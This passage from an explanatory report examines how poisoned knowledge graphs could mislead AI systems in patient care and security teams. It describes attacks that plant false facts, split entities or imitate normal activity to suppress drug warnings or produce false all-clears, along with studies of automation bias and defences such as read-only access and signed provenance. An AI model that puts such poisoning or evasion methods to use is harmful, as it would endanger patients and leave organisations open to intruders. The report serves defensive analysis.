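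Whether the findings of *Oracle Poisoning* apply to an organisation depends on how it has set up its graph. *Oracle Poisoning* also assesses four other code-analysis platforms from their public documentation and concludes that one of them, Sourcegraph, meets all five conditions. It includes no clinical or threat intelligence graph. Write access is the condition most likely to differ. If the agent's account can only read the graph, a user can't change it through the agent, although false facts can still arrive through documents and imported databases. Provenance is also uncertain, because a graph may store the source of each fact without the model receiving it.

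Doctors and security analysts often ask questions as direct as the one that misled all nine models, such as whether a patient can safely take two drugs together or whether a server belongs to a known attacker. A request for all possible explanations of a patient's symptoms is closer to the open-ended question that produced more cautious answers. The software code results give reason to expect the same pattern in medicine and threat intelligence, but the experiments above did not compare direct and open-ended questions in either field.

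The agent experiments also left out the independent evidence that doctors and analysts normally have. The models in the main test had one source of information and no patient to examine or computer to inspect. A false entry may be easier to catch when it contradicts a blood test or a system log, if the person or agent looks at both.

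## What a wrong answer does in patient care

A wrong answer harms a patient only if it affects what somebody does. Such answers reach hospitals and clinics through clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians suggestions or warnings about a patient's diagnosis or treatment. A false recommendation can lead a clinician to do something useless or harmful, such as prescribing the wrong drug, while a missing warning leaves the clinician's own mistake uncorrected. Clinicians can reject a false recommendation, but when a warning is missing, they see the same thing as when there is nothing to warn about.

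### One missing warning, step by step

In an invented example, a 72-year-old woman takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. She develops a urinary infection in hospital, and her doctor asks an AI system which antibiotic to give. The system searches a medical knowledge graph and suggests co-trimoxazole. It should also warn the doctor that this antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin and can cause serious bleeding, but it doesn't.

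An attacker could suppress a drug interaction warning without deleting anything from the graph. ROAR's targeted attacks pushed right answers out of the top five by adding false facts and bait. Wen and colleagues' edits to an article split one thing into several nodes, and a check on a prescription that points to one node will miss an interaction stored under another. Neither team tried to suppress a drug warning in hospital software, and many interaction checkers use curated databases, which are harder for an outsider to reach.

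The doctor may already know about this interaction because it is well known, but she would depend more on the software with a rarer pair of drugs. A clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, said that medication alerts are helpful and "will change clinical management". If no alert appears, someone used to getting them may assume that the software has checked the combination and found no problem.

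She then enters the order. The ordering software may run its own interaction check, which helps only if it uses a different source. Next, a pharmacist compares the order with the patient's other drugs. This is the best chance of stopping the mistake, but the pharmacist may rely on the same database or on an incomplete list of the patient's drugs. The nurse who gives the tablets checks that the patient, drug and dose match the order, which doesn't catch a mistake in the order itself.

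Over the next few days, the warfarin's effect grows stronger. A blood test would show this before any harm occurs, but if nobody orders one, the first sign may be bleeding. The doctor who treats the bleeding will probably recognise the interaction and stop the antibiotic, but other patients remain at risk until the graph is corrected. The hospital may record a prescribing error and not investigate further. Nobody will find the fault in the graph unless they ask why the software gave no warning.

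### Missing warnings last longer than false ones

The closest evidence from real hospitals comes from accidents. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital. They estimated how many alerts were missing or extra by comparing the alert rate during each failure with the normal rate before and after it.

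| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | Over three years | 9,774 missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone edited the rule, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 missing |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra |
| Aspirin and similar drugs for heart disease | An outside drug classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 extra |

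Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats and can disturb the thyroid, so the software reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the reminder still checked for 40. Records for patients already on the drug kept the old code, and new patients weren't due a test for a year, so the number of reminders fell only gradually. Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013, when he tried to demonstrate the reminder and it didn't appear. A knowledge graph that splits one drug between two nodes would fail in the same way.

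The lead alert stopped much more abruptly but still stayed off for 850 days. Someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status without specifying which values should count, so no child met them. The rule worked again once someone removed the conditions. Neither change appeared in the hospital's change log, and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

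After the upgrade, the software issued extra alerts, including one suggesting a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy, and doctors reported them almost at once. The aspirin failure is the closest of the four to a poisoned graph, because the alert's rule was correct but its source of knowledge, an outside service, was wrong. After a server restart, that service listed no aspirin-type drugs, so the software told doctors to start them for patients already taking them. Users complained immediately, but the hospital's teams needed weeks to find the cause.

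These figures count alerts, not patients, and one patient can trigger the same alert many times. The study doesn't show how many people were harmed. Similar failures are common elsewhere. In a small survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 of 29 hospital information chiefs had seen at least one malfunction, and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users. Relying on user reports works poorly for missing alerts, because users rarely report something they didn't see. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) later described nine more cases from several organisations, again with both false and missing alerts.

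A larger accident at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) affected drug-interaction warnings. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) describes how a new records system sent the wrong drug identifiers to a database it shared with the VA's older system. When a patient from a hospital on the new system visited one on the old system, the software there checked new prescriptions against the wrong drugs, so its checks for interactions, allergies and duplicate orders became unreliable.

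The errors began in October 2020, and staff discovered them in March 2023. Before launch, testers had confirmed that the data left the new system but not that it was still accurate when the old system used it. A software patch corrected new prescriptions within about a week, but the wrong identifiers for about 120,000 patients stayed in the database. About 67,000 of these patients had also received prescriptions at old-system hospitals. Further faults raised the number of patients potentially at risk to about 250,000, and at the time of the inspection the VA didn't know whether any of them had been harmed. The VA Office of Inspector General had closed all nine of its recommendations by August 2025.

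*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment comparing missing and false alerts. In it, 120 Australian medical students in their final two years prescribed for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one drug dangerous for that patient. Students worked with no alerts, with correct alerts, or with wrong alerts, which missed the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one.

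| Mistake | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out a safe drug | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Students with wrong alerts missed dangerous drugs more often than students with no alerts, even though they had a reliable drug reference in the software and the researchers had told them to check every alert against it. Interruptions and longer drug lists made no significant difference. The missing alert may not explain the whole increase, because the false alert on the same list may have distracted students from the dangerous drug. Students also knew when the alerts were switched off, which may have made them more careful. An attack that suppresses a single warning in an otherwise working system would add no false alert and give users no hint that they needed to check for themselves.

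### How clinicians respond to wrong advice from AI

Lyell and colleagues were measuring automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own evidence or judgement. Recent trials have tested it with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

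Doctors who received only correct AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over six cases, so if the wrong advice lowered scores only on the three cases where it appeared, the difference on those was about 28 points. The 14 points combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the trial had no group without AI to separate the two. Even a doctor who spotted every error would have lacked the three correct answers that the other group received.

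Other studies compared wrong advice with no advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians in nine US states made treatment decisions for patients with acute respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions made the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI, and they overtreated and undertreated more patients. When the system withheld its wrong predictions, overall accuracy recovered, but the clinicians still left more patients who needed treatment untreated. They may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that the patient was well. The researchers didn't find this increase in untreated patients among clinicians who had used AI before.

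*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that 111 medical students were less accurate with misleading explanations than with none, while correct explanations gave no significant benefit. The students' confidence didn't reliably show which answers were wrong, so a supervisor couldn't have found the mistakes by asking how sure they were.

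The effect of wrong AI suggestions varies widely between studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of automation bias of about 7% among people reading pathology images, counting only errors that they would probably not have made without the AI. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but it appeared to make its effects more severe.

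Experience usually helps people resist wrong AI advice. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experts and more confident users were less likely to follow it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which lay people's accuracy fell by about 21% when the AI gave a wrong answer with a fluent explanation, while doctors' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The trial in Pakistan doesn't necessarily contradict this, because its comparison group received correct advice. Dratsch and colleagues' results do suggest that experience offers limited protection, since even their most experienced readers made many more mistakes when the AI was wrong.

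A warning seems to help more when it concerns the case at hand. The instruction to double-check didn't prevent the mistakes that Lyell and colleagues observed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, however, general warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases when they classified tissue samples. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors trained in using AI consulted ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice was wrong in three of the six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each piece of advice, a traffic-light rating that combined the assessments of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the uncertainty range was wide (1.4 to 13.9 points). The rating would protect less well against a poisoned graph if the other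 models drew on the same graph.

Most of these experiments used far more wrong advice than a user would meet in practice. This could make the bias look larger than it is, because participants had many chances to be misled, or smaller, because they had many chances to notice that the system was unreliable. A backdoor attack leaves nearly all other answers correct, so a doctor who uses the system every day would have good reason to trust it when the false answer appears.

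### Do the other checks stop most errors?

Clinicians don't simply do what software tells them, and many medical errors never reach a patient because somebody catches them. Some recent trials support this. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* tested AMIE, an experimental medical AI system from Google. General cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of its responses, but they usually caught these errors, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. In another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the notes of doctors with a chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without it, so there was no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's conclusions.

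Clinicians also ignored a lot of advice in a trial of decision support in everyday primary care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports an expert review of 1,000 pieces of advice that the software gave after flagging something in a clinician's notes as wrong or harmful. The experts considered 4.2% of this advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. But the experts judged the clinicians' decisions justified in only 28.4% of cases. The clinicians clearly weren't following the software blindly, but they often disregarded good advice, so they wouldn't necessarily recognise bad advice either.

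These trials tested accidental AI mistakes, and the cardiologists often described AMIE's as mild. In one case it assumed a patient's sex, and in another it reported a feature not explicitly mentioned in the heart scan. A doctor can catch such errors by checking the record. An attacker would choose errors that fit the record, as Yang, Zheng and colleagues did with their altered scan reports.

Later checks also protect patients less if they depend on the same source. A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

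harmful orders that reach patients = opportunities × share the prescriber misses × share the pharmacist misses

Suppose a hospital has 200 opportunities a year to prescribe a dangerous combination of two drugs. If prescribers perform like the students in Lyell and colleagues' study, they miss 8% with a working warning and 78% without it. Suppose also that pharmacists miss 20% of the dangerous orders that reach them, or 70% if their own software lacks the same warning. The 20% and 70% are invented.

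- Warning works: 200 × 0.08 × 0.2 ≈ 3
- Only the prescriber's warning is missing: 200 × 0.78 × 0.2 ≈ 31
- Both warnings are missing: 200 × 0.78 × 0.7 ≈ 109

Experienced doctors would probably do better than students, so the real numbers should be lower. In the second case, the pharmacist still stops four out of five mistakes, yet ten times as many patients receive the dangerous combination as before. A missing warning can therefore cause serious harm even when human checks stop most errors.

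Once the VA learned about its wrong identifiers, it told prescribers and pharmacists to replace the automatic checks with manual ones. The VA Office of Inspector General considered these manual checks complex, slow and unsustainable. For the previous two years, nobody had known to do them. Sometimes patients catch the error after staff have missed it. MDedge's *Could EHR Pharmacy Errors Put Veterans at Risk?* describes a patient in a residential programme who began to behave unusually after going without prednisone, a steroid. The nurse couldn't find the drug on the patient's medication list. The patient eventually found the active order on their phone and went to an emergency department.

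### How many patients one error can reach

A doctor's mistake usually affects one patient at a time, but an error in a shared source can recur wherever that source is used. QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. British general practitioners use such scores to decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. The software company TPP built QRISK2 into SystmOne, its medical records system. The formula and the records used different codes for the same conditions, and the translation between them contained mistakes and omissions, so the calculator could miss part of a patient's medical history when it filled itself in from the record. Scores were unaffected if the doctor cleared the form and typed in the details.

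The error dated from 2009, and TPP identified it in April 2016. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), GPs had to review an estimated 260,000 to 270,000 patients, about 100 at each of 2,600 practices. This is an estimate of patients to review, not of patients injured. TPP said that most scores were only slightly wrong and would not have changed the treatment. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to be low.

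A small error matters most near the threshold for treatment. By 2016, English guidance recommended offering statins to people whose risk exceeded 10% if lifestyle changes didn't help or weren't suitable. Someone with a true risk of 11% but a displayed score of 9% might not have been offered one. Any resulting heart attack could come years later, and many people with correct scores also have heart attacks, so no single case would show that the software was at fault.

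Even a review couldn't fully reconstruct what had happened. NHS England told GPs in a letter, published in Pulse's *In full*, that the recalculated scores used patients' current data, so a higher score might reflect the corrected codes, or just greater age or a new illness. Nobody could know what the scores of patients already taking statins would have been without treatment.

Delayed outcomes are also weak evidence for the doctor. Experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* suggest that doctors may not learn from outcomes that contradict an AI. Digital Health Insights describes one in which an AI labelled some patients with an invented disease as highly sensitive to a treatment and others as not. The treatment worked moderately well in both groups, but doctors still tended to believe the AI's distinction. The experiment was much simpler than clinical practice, where doctors also know their patients'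 histories, but it gives a reason to doubt that doctors would discover a false fact just by watching how their patients do.

A false fact about a rare disease could harm fewer people than one about a common disease, but it might last longer because the checks are weaker. A doctor who sees one case in a career can't compare it with others, and there may be few specialists or guidelines to consult. The graph also holds less evidence against the false fact, as with the rare drugs in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

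### Deliberate manipulation

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone deliberately poisoning a clinical knowledge base. The Surgisphere papers were aimed at medical journals, not at hospital software. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* opens with a hypothetical insider who adds 250 altered images to a training set of a million, causing an AI system to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients for years. Laboratory studies have shown that such attacks can work.

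An attack may still have gone unnoticed. The VA took more than two years to notice an accident that nobody was hiding, and a planted fact could easily pass for an ordinary error.

In the closest deliberate case, a software company manipulated its own product. Practice Fusion supplied free medical records software to about 30,000 US practices. In 2020, it admitted taking nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer to create an alert that would increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the manufacturer's marketing department helped design the alert. It asked about a patient's pain and then listed treatments ranging from a referral to an opioid. It left out the recommendations in new federal guidelines to prefer non-opioid treatments and, where opioids were necessary, short-acting ones.

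This case shows that someone can have a commercial motive for corrupting medical advice and that one change can reach doctors across a country, although it wasn't knowledge poisoning by an outsider, because the company controlled the software and its alerts. *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reports that the alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and spring 2019. According to Filter, the companies found that doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than their peers. That comparison doesn't prove that the alert caused the difference, since the two groups may have treated different patients. Doctors saw the alert for about three years, but the payment behind it became public only through a government investigation.

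## What a wrong answer does in a security team

A security analyst investigates someone who gains from her mistakes, whereas a doctor and a patient normally both want the right diagnosis. The intruder creates much of the evidence she works from, may be able to see how her team responds, and can change methods when a defence works. A wrong answer may lead the team to miss an intrusion, apply a useless fix, blame the wrong attacker or block the organisation's own services.

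### From the first alarm to the closed ticket

In an invented example, a company has 300 internet-connected cameras that run BusyBox. After a burst of login attempts, 40 of them stop responding. An analyst asks an AI system which malware attacks devices like these and what will stop it. The malware is BrickerBot, which permanently damages devices. But someone has planted false facts in the knowledge graph, so the system names Mirai and recommends a credential reset, which is useless against BrickerBot.

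The answer fits most of what she has seen, since both kinds of malware attack BusyBox devices. She resets the passwords on the 260 working cameras and asks a technician to restart the other 40. None of them restarts. This is the best chance to catch the mistake, because Mirai takes over devices and needs them working. But if the technician orders replacements without telling her, she records the cause as Mirai and closes the ticket. The next night, BrickerBot destroys more cameras, which the company could have saved by taking them off the internet.

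The closed ticket can also mislead the next analyst. If the company adds its past cases to the graph, the record of a Mirai infection will look like independent support for the planted facts, even though it was based on them.

A fix can also work and still leave an intruder with access. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from 2021, when hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange mail servers. Some advisories said that Microsoft's patches fully solved the problem. Others warned that web shells, small programs that let an intruder return, could remain on a patched server. The conflicting advice led a system based on the Qwen language model to overstate how much the patches fixed. A team that stopped work after patching could have left the hackers a way back in.

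### Analysts question alarms more than reassurance

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied how much of an AI's answer remains when a security ticket is closed. They built an agent for a large university's security operations centre that searched logs and threat intelligence, judged whether each alert was malicious, and recommended what to do. Six analysts used it on 108 real tickets between April and July 2026, and the researchers compared its drafts with the reports the analysts filed.

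The analysts kept at least some of the agent's text in 91% of tickets, its verdict in 67% and its recommendation in 69%. Nearly all their corrections made the verdict less serious or the response smaller. They removed an action the agent had proposed in 34 tickets and added one in none. They made the verdict more serious only twice, both times when the agent had been uncertain. The published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts.

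The analysts weren't necessarily careless, since most alerts are false alarms and they had information that the agent lacked. For example, 15 of the alerts it labelled uncertain came from a type of network tunnel that students at the university often set up. Nobody independently checked which verdicts were right, and three of the six analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets. Still, "benign" was the only verdict these analysts never overruled, and an attacker could exploit this by getting the agent to call an intrusion benign.

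The analysts did catch one mistake that resembled the effect of a poisoned source. An alert included a link to a known malware sample as background information. The agent reported the sample as if it were on the computer under investigation, although the agent had found no trace there. The analyst closed the alert as benign.

Analysts used the agent much more once it attached screenshots of the web pages it had consulted. In the four weeks before that, they used it on only three tickets. A screenshot shows that the agent didn't invent a search result, but the result may still be false. If someone plants a false entry in a threat feed, the screenshot will show that entry on the feed's genuine page.

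Language models also seem to check alarms more carefully than reassurance. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to find flaws in code using notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models often looked for the check and found it. The study didn't involve threat graphs, but it gives a reason to doubt that a second model would catch a false all-clear from the first.

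Many security staff are wary of relying on AI. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of 25 practitioners, most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing incidents. That division is hard to keep when the draft report already contains a verdict, as it did at the university.

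Wrong advice may affect trained people less than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. On easy examples, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. However, cadets aren't security analysts, and the answers in a security investigation are rarely as easy to check as those examples.

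*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes Microsoft's trial of its own security assistant with 149 novices. Those using it worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate. These averages don't show how the novices would have acted if an attacker had chosen which wrong answers the assistant gave.

### Intruders who imitate normal activity

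An intruder can cause a false all-clear without changing any stored fact. Some detection systems record activity on a computer as a graph, with programs, files and network connections as nodes and events as links. Researchers call this a provenance graph, where "provenance" means the history of events on a machine, not the source of a fact. The system learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when part of the graph looks different.

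*Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) showed that intruders can hide by surrounding an attack with ordinary activity. The attack stays the same, but its part of the graph comes to resemble the parts around harmless programs. On public datasets, this imitation evaded the detectors every time, and the paper found it feasible in live attacks too.

This is closer to ROAR's query misguiding, because the deception is in the evidence. It isn't knowledge poisoning, since every event in such a graph really happened.

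*ProvAgent* (2026) presents a newer detector whose performance stayed stable against the same imitation on one dataset. It learns what each kind of program normally does, so activity unusual for that kind of program looks more suspicious. This is an improvement, but the imitation was designed to fool older detectors. An intruder who knew about the new one could try to hide the attack among activity that is normal for each program.

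An intruder who still has access may notice new passwords or blocked addresses and work out which clue gave the attack away. If the team does nothing, the intruder learns that the deception worked and has more time to steal data or spread to other machines. In medicine, someone who poisons a graph from outside may never find out whether a doctor followed the false advice. Diseases can adapt to treatment, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, but they don't do so by studying the hospital's software.

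### The wrong suspect at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in PyeongChang, South Korea, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers that supported the games. The part that erased files resembled earlier malware from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to attacks that the US government has blamed on North Korea. Its "Rich header", a hidden record of the tools that a programmer used to build a file, was identical to the one in the Lazarus malware.

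Researchers at the security company Kaspersky explained on their blog, Securelist, why they didn't believe this clue. The header indicated that the programmer had used Visual Studio 6, an old Microsoft tool. But the file referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when that tool was new, and it started with code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The researchers concluded that the attackers had copied the header from Lazarus's malware. They also found a version of the file from the day of the attack with a genuine-looking header, probably because the attackers forgot to fake it in their hurry.

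Kaspersky noticed the match with Lazarus on 13 February, and its explanation became public more than three weeks later. A mistake in the meantime could have been serious. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) points out that wrongly blaming North Korea could have led to sanctions or even war. In October 2020, a US grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this and other attacks. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) states that the charges are accusations that have not yet been proved in court.

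The clue in this case, which didn't involve a poisoned knowledge graph, could also mislead an analyst using an accurate one. A threat graph could truthfully record that this header appears in Lazarus's malware, and if she entered the header as evidence, she would get Lazarus as the suspect. If she believed the answer, she would search her network for the wrong group's methods and servers. If the graph's builders had also imported early reports that named Lazarus, the graph would have stored the error as fact, and the error would have affected later investigations.

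### Where language models fail with threat intelligence

Meng and colleagues measured how language models handle intelligence of this kind, from working out what happened to choosing a response. They used existing test sets and real threat reports to test general models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and models with extra training in security. They sorted the failures into three categories.

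| Type of failure | What goes wrong | General models | Security models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The model connects things that merely appear together | 20% | 12% |
| Contradictory knowledge | Sources disagree, or old advice conflicts with new | 36% | 26% |
| Constrained generalisation | The model applies familiar patterns to an unfamiliar threat | 34% | 31% |

The percentages are shares of all test cases. A case can belong to more than one category, so the percentages don't add up to a total failure rate. The researchers identified most failures by comparing answers with reference texts and checked fewer than 2% of cases by hand at each stage, so the figures are best read as estimates.

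Within the second category, the most common problem was conflicting reports about an attack, which affected 25% of cases for general models and 19% for security models. Much of this conflict arises without any attacker, because companies see different parts of the same campaign. But since disagreement alone may make the model's answer unreliable, a planted report doesn't have to replace the true ones to do damage.

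Security training reduced some errors and increased others. The security models relied too heavily on memorised patterns in 18% of cases, compared with 3% for general models, and overlooked local circumstances in 14%, compared with 8%. A model that has learned to associate a tool with a particular group can identify the wrong group when another one uses the tool.

In 2023, hackers exploited MOVEit, a file-transfer program. A model attributed the attack to a group called Silence because of malware called Truebot, but later evidence pointed only to another group, Cl0p. The model also underestimated how many organisations the attack would affect, because it treated the case as typical ransomware with a single victim.

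Planted clues were difficult for every model. Scores for detecting false flags ranged from 0.29 to 0.68, where 1 means a model found every false flag and raised no false alarms. GPT-5 scored highest, and it also named the right attacker in 89% of ordinary cases. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a model good at ordinary attribution may still miss a false flag like Olympic Destroyer's. Newer models may do better, although some threats will always be more recent than a model's training.

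### How one error reaches many organisations

Threat feeds let organisations learn from attacks on others, but they also spread mistakes. Jia and colleagues warn that false intelligence in a shared source can make analysts investigate threats that don't exist, apply ineffective fixes, misconfigure important services and overlook real attacks. An AI agent may make this worse if one false document leads it to search for others that support the same conclusion.

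Automatic response can turn a false entry into an outage before anyone reads it. Suppose an attacker lists the address of a popular payment service on a threat feed as a malware server. A shop's firewall imports the feed and blocks the address, so customers can no longer pay. If 2,000 organisations subscribe to the feed, 30% of them block addresses automatically and half of those use the payment service, one entry causes 300 outages. Other feeds may copy the entry, so an analyst who looks up the address could find it on several lists and mistake the copies for independent confirmation. Deleting the original entry won't restore the service at organisations that still hold a copy.

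The university's agent couldn't cause this kind of damage because Banstola and colleagues gave it tools that could only read data. It couldn't change a firewall, for example, though a wrong answer might still waste an analyst's time.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows how far faulty security content can spread, although it was neither an attack nor a failure of a knowledge graph. CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for intruders and regularly receives new descriptions of suspicious behaviour. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of the software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent out the descriptions faster, without staging them, so that the software could respond to new threats.

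At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update that made Windows computers crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new description in the update that required the software to read 21 input values when it had only 20. Earlier tests had not exposed the gap because they accepted anything in the 21st place. The program that checked new content also assumed that all 21 values would be there.

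CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate reported by Cybersecurity Dive. Repairs took much longer because staff needed direct access to each computer.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruption detected at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 were directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing scans, reading health records and monitoring unborn babies. Network scans showed that 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, but 8% were down for more than 48. The researchers observed the hospitals' systems over the internet, so they couldn't tell whether any patients came to harm.

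A false fact could spread just as quickly, and the technical checks that CrowdStrike added wouldn't necessarily stop it, because a false entry can be correctly formatted. It might also be harder to notice. The July fault was obvious within minutes because computers crashed, but an entry that makes security software ignore an intruder's file would cause no visible failure.

None of these incidents is a confirmed poisoning of a threat graph. The attackers behind Olympic Destroyer planted their clue in the malware itself, CrowdStrike's update was an accident, and the altered ransomware samples on VirusTotal came from researchers. Organisations rarely disclose such attacks, so some may have gone unreported.

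### How the harms compare with those in medicine

The same kind of false fact can have quite different consequences in the two fields.

| | Patient care | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days for a dangerous drug combination, years for a missed preventive treatment | Minutes for an automatic block, possibly much longer for a hidden intruder |
| Reversibility | Doctors can stop a treatment but may not be able to undo an injury | Staff can lift a block but can't recover the secrecy of stolen data |
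| Reach | Many patients, usually through separate decisions by clinicians | Many organisations at once if the response is automatic |
| Who notices | Clinicians notice odd advice, but often nobody notices a missing warning | Users notice an outage, but perhaps only the intruder knows about a missed intrusion |

Security teams usually have less time to check an answer, because an intruder may already be at work. Waiting a day to confirm a report can give the intruder another day to steal data or spread to other machines.

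Checking also uses up time the AI is supposed to save. Banstola and colleagues estimate that their agent cut the time per ticket by 30–50% for its most frequent users. If analysts had to repeat every search to guard against false sources, they would lose most of that saving. They could reasonably reserve the most thorough checks for answers that would lead them to close a serious alert or cut off an important service.

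A medical error usually does more direct harm to an individual, but a security failure can harm patients too. In 2017, NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world, infected Heritage Valley, a two-hospital health system in Pennsylvania. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Heritage Valley lost cardiology, radiology and surgery computer systems for about a week and administrative systems for almost a month. A poisoned graph didn't cause that attack, but if a hospital's security team missed a similar intrusion because of a false fact in its graph, doctors could lose the records and test results they need to catch their own mistakes.

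## Technical defences and how well they have worked

Defenders can restrict who writes to a graph, check what goes into it, remove suspicious facts, or check the answers it produces. Limits on who can write are the most dependable, because they don't require anyone to judge whether a statement is true. But they don't stop false statements that come from a source the organisation already trusts. The other defences mostly have to tell false facts from true ones, and they tend to lose true facts or correct answers in the process.

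Most of the experiments used attackers who didn't know about the defence, which probably makes the defences look better than they would be in practice. In one study of plain document retrieval, a ranking program suppressed planted text until the attacker changed about 1% of the characters, which restored most of the attack's success.

### Who can write to the graph

An AI agent that only needs to read a graph shouldn't be able to change it. Neo4j, the database used in *Oracle Poisoning*, offers read-only roles, so replacing a shared account that has write access typically takes one change to the connection settings. The protection is the same for every language model and causes no false alarms. However, organisations that want agents to add to the graph, for example to record the outcome of an investigation, would have to build a separate route for those additions.

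An attacker blocked from this route can still steal an administrator's password, tamper with the software that imports data, or publish a false document for that software to read.

Organisations can also log the time of every change and the account that made it. *Oracle Poisoning* suggests looking for manual entries of a kind that normally arrives in bulk imports, and for changes to security labels outside the usual repair process. A log helps only after a false entry has been made, and users rely on that entry until somebody notices it. These checks can miss a false fact that arrives through the normal import, because its record looks like any other.

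The paper also proposes signed provenance but doesn't test it. Each entry would carry a digital signature that ties its current contents to the import, source document or administrator's action that produced them. If an intruder edited the entry without the signing key, the signature would no longer match, and the software could warn the agent that the entry was unverified. This would require new software, because the existing connections between agents and databases don't pass on provenance records.

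A signature can prove where an entry came from, but not that it is true. The import software would sign a claim from a fraudulent journal paper just as it signs any other. If the paper were later retracted, staff could still use the signatures to find and clean up every entry that came from it.

### What gets into the graph

Checking the text of new documents has worked poorly. Yang and colleagues built a check with GPT-4 to tell their fake abstracts from real ones, and 78.2% of the fakes passed even its strict setting.

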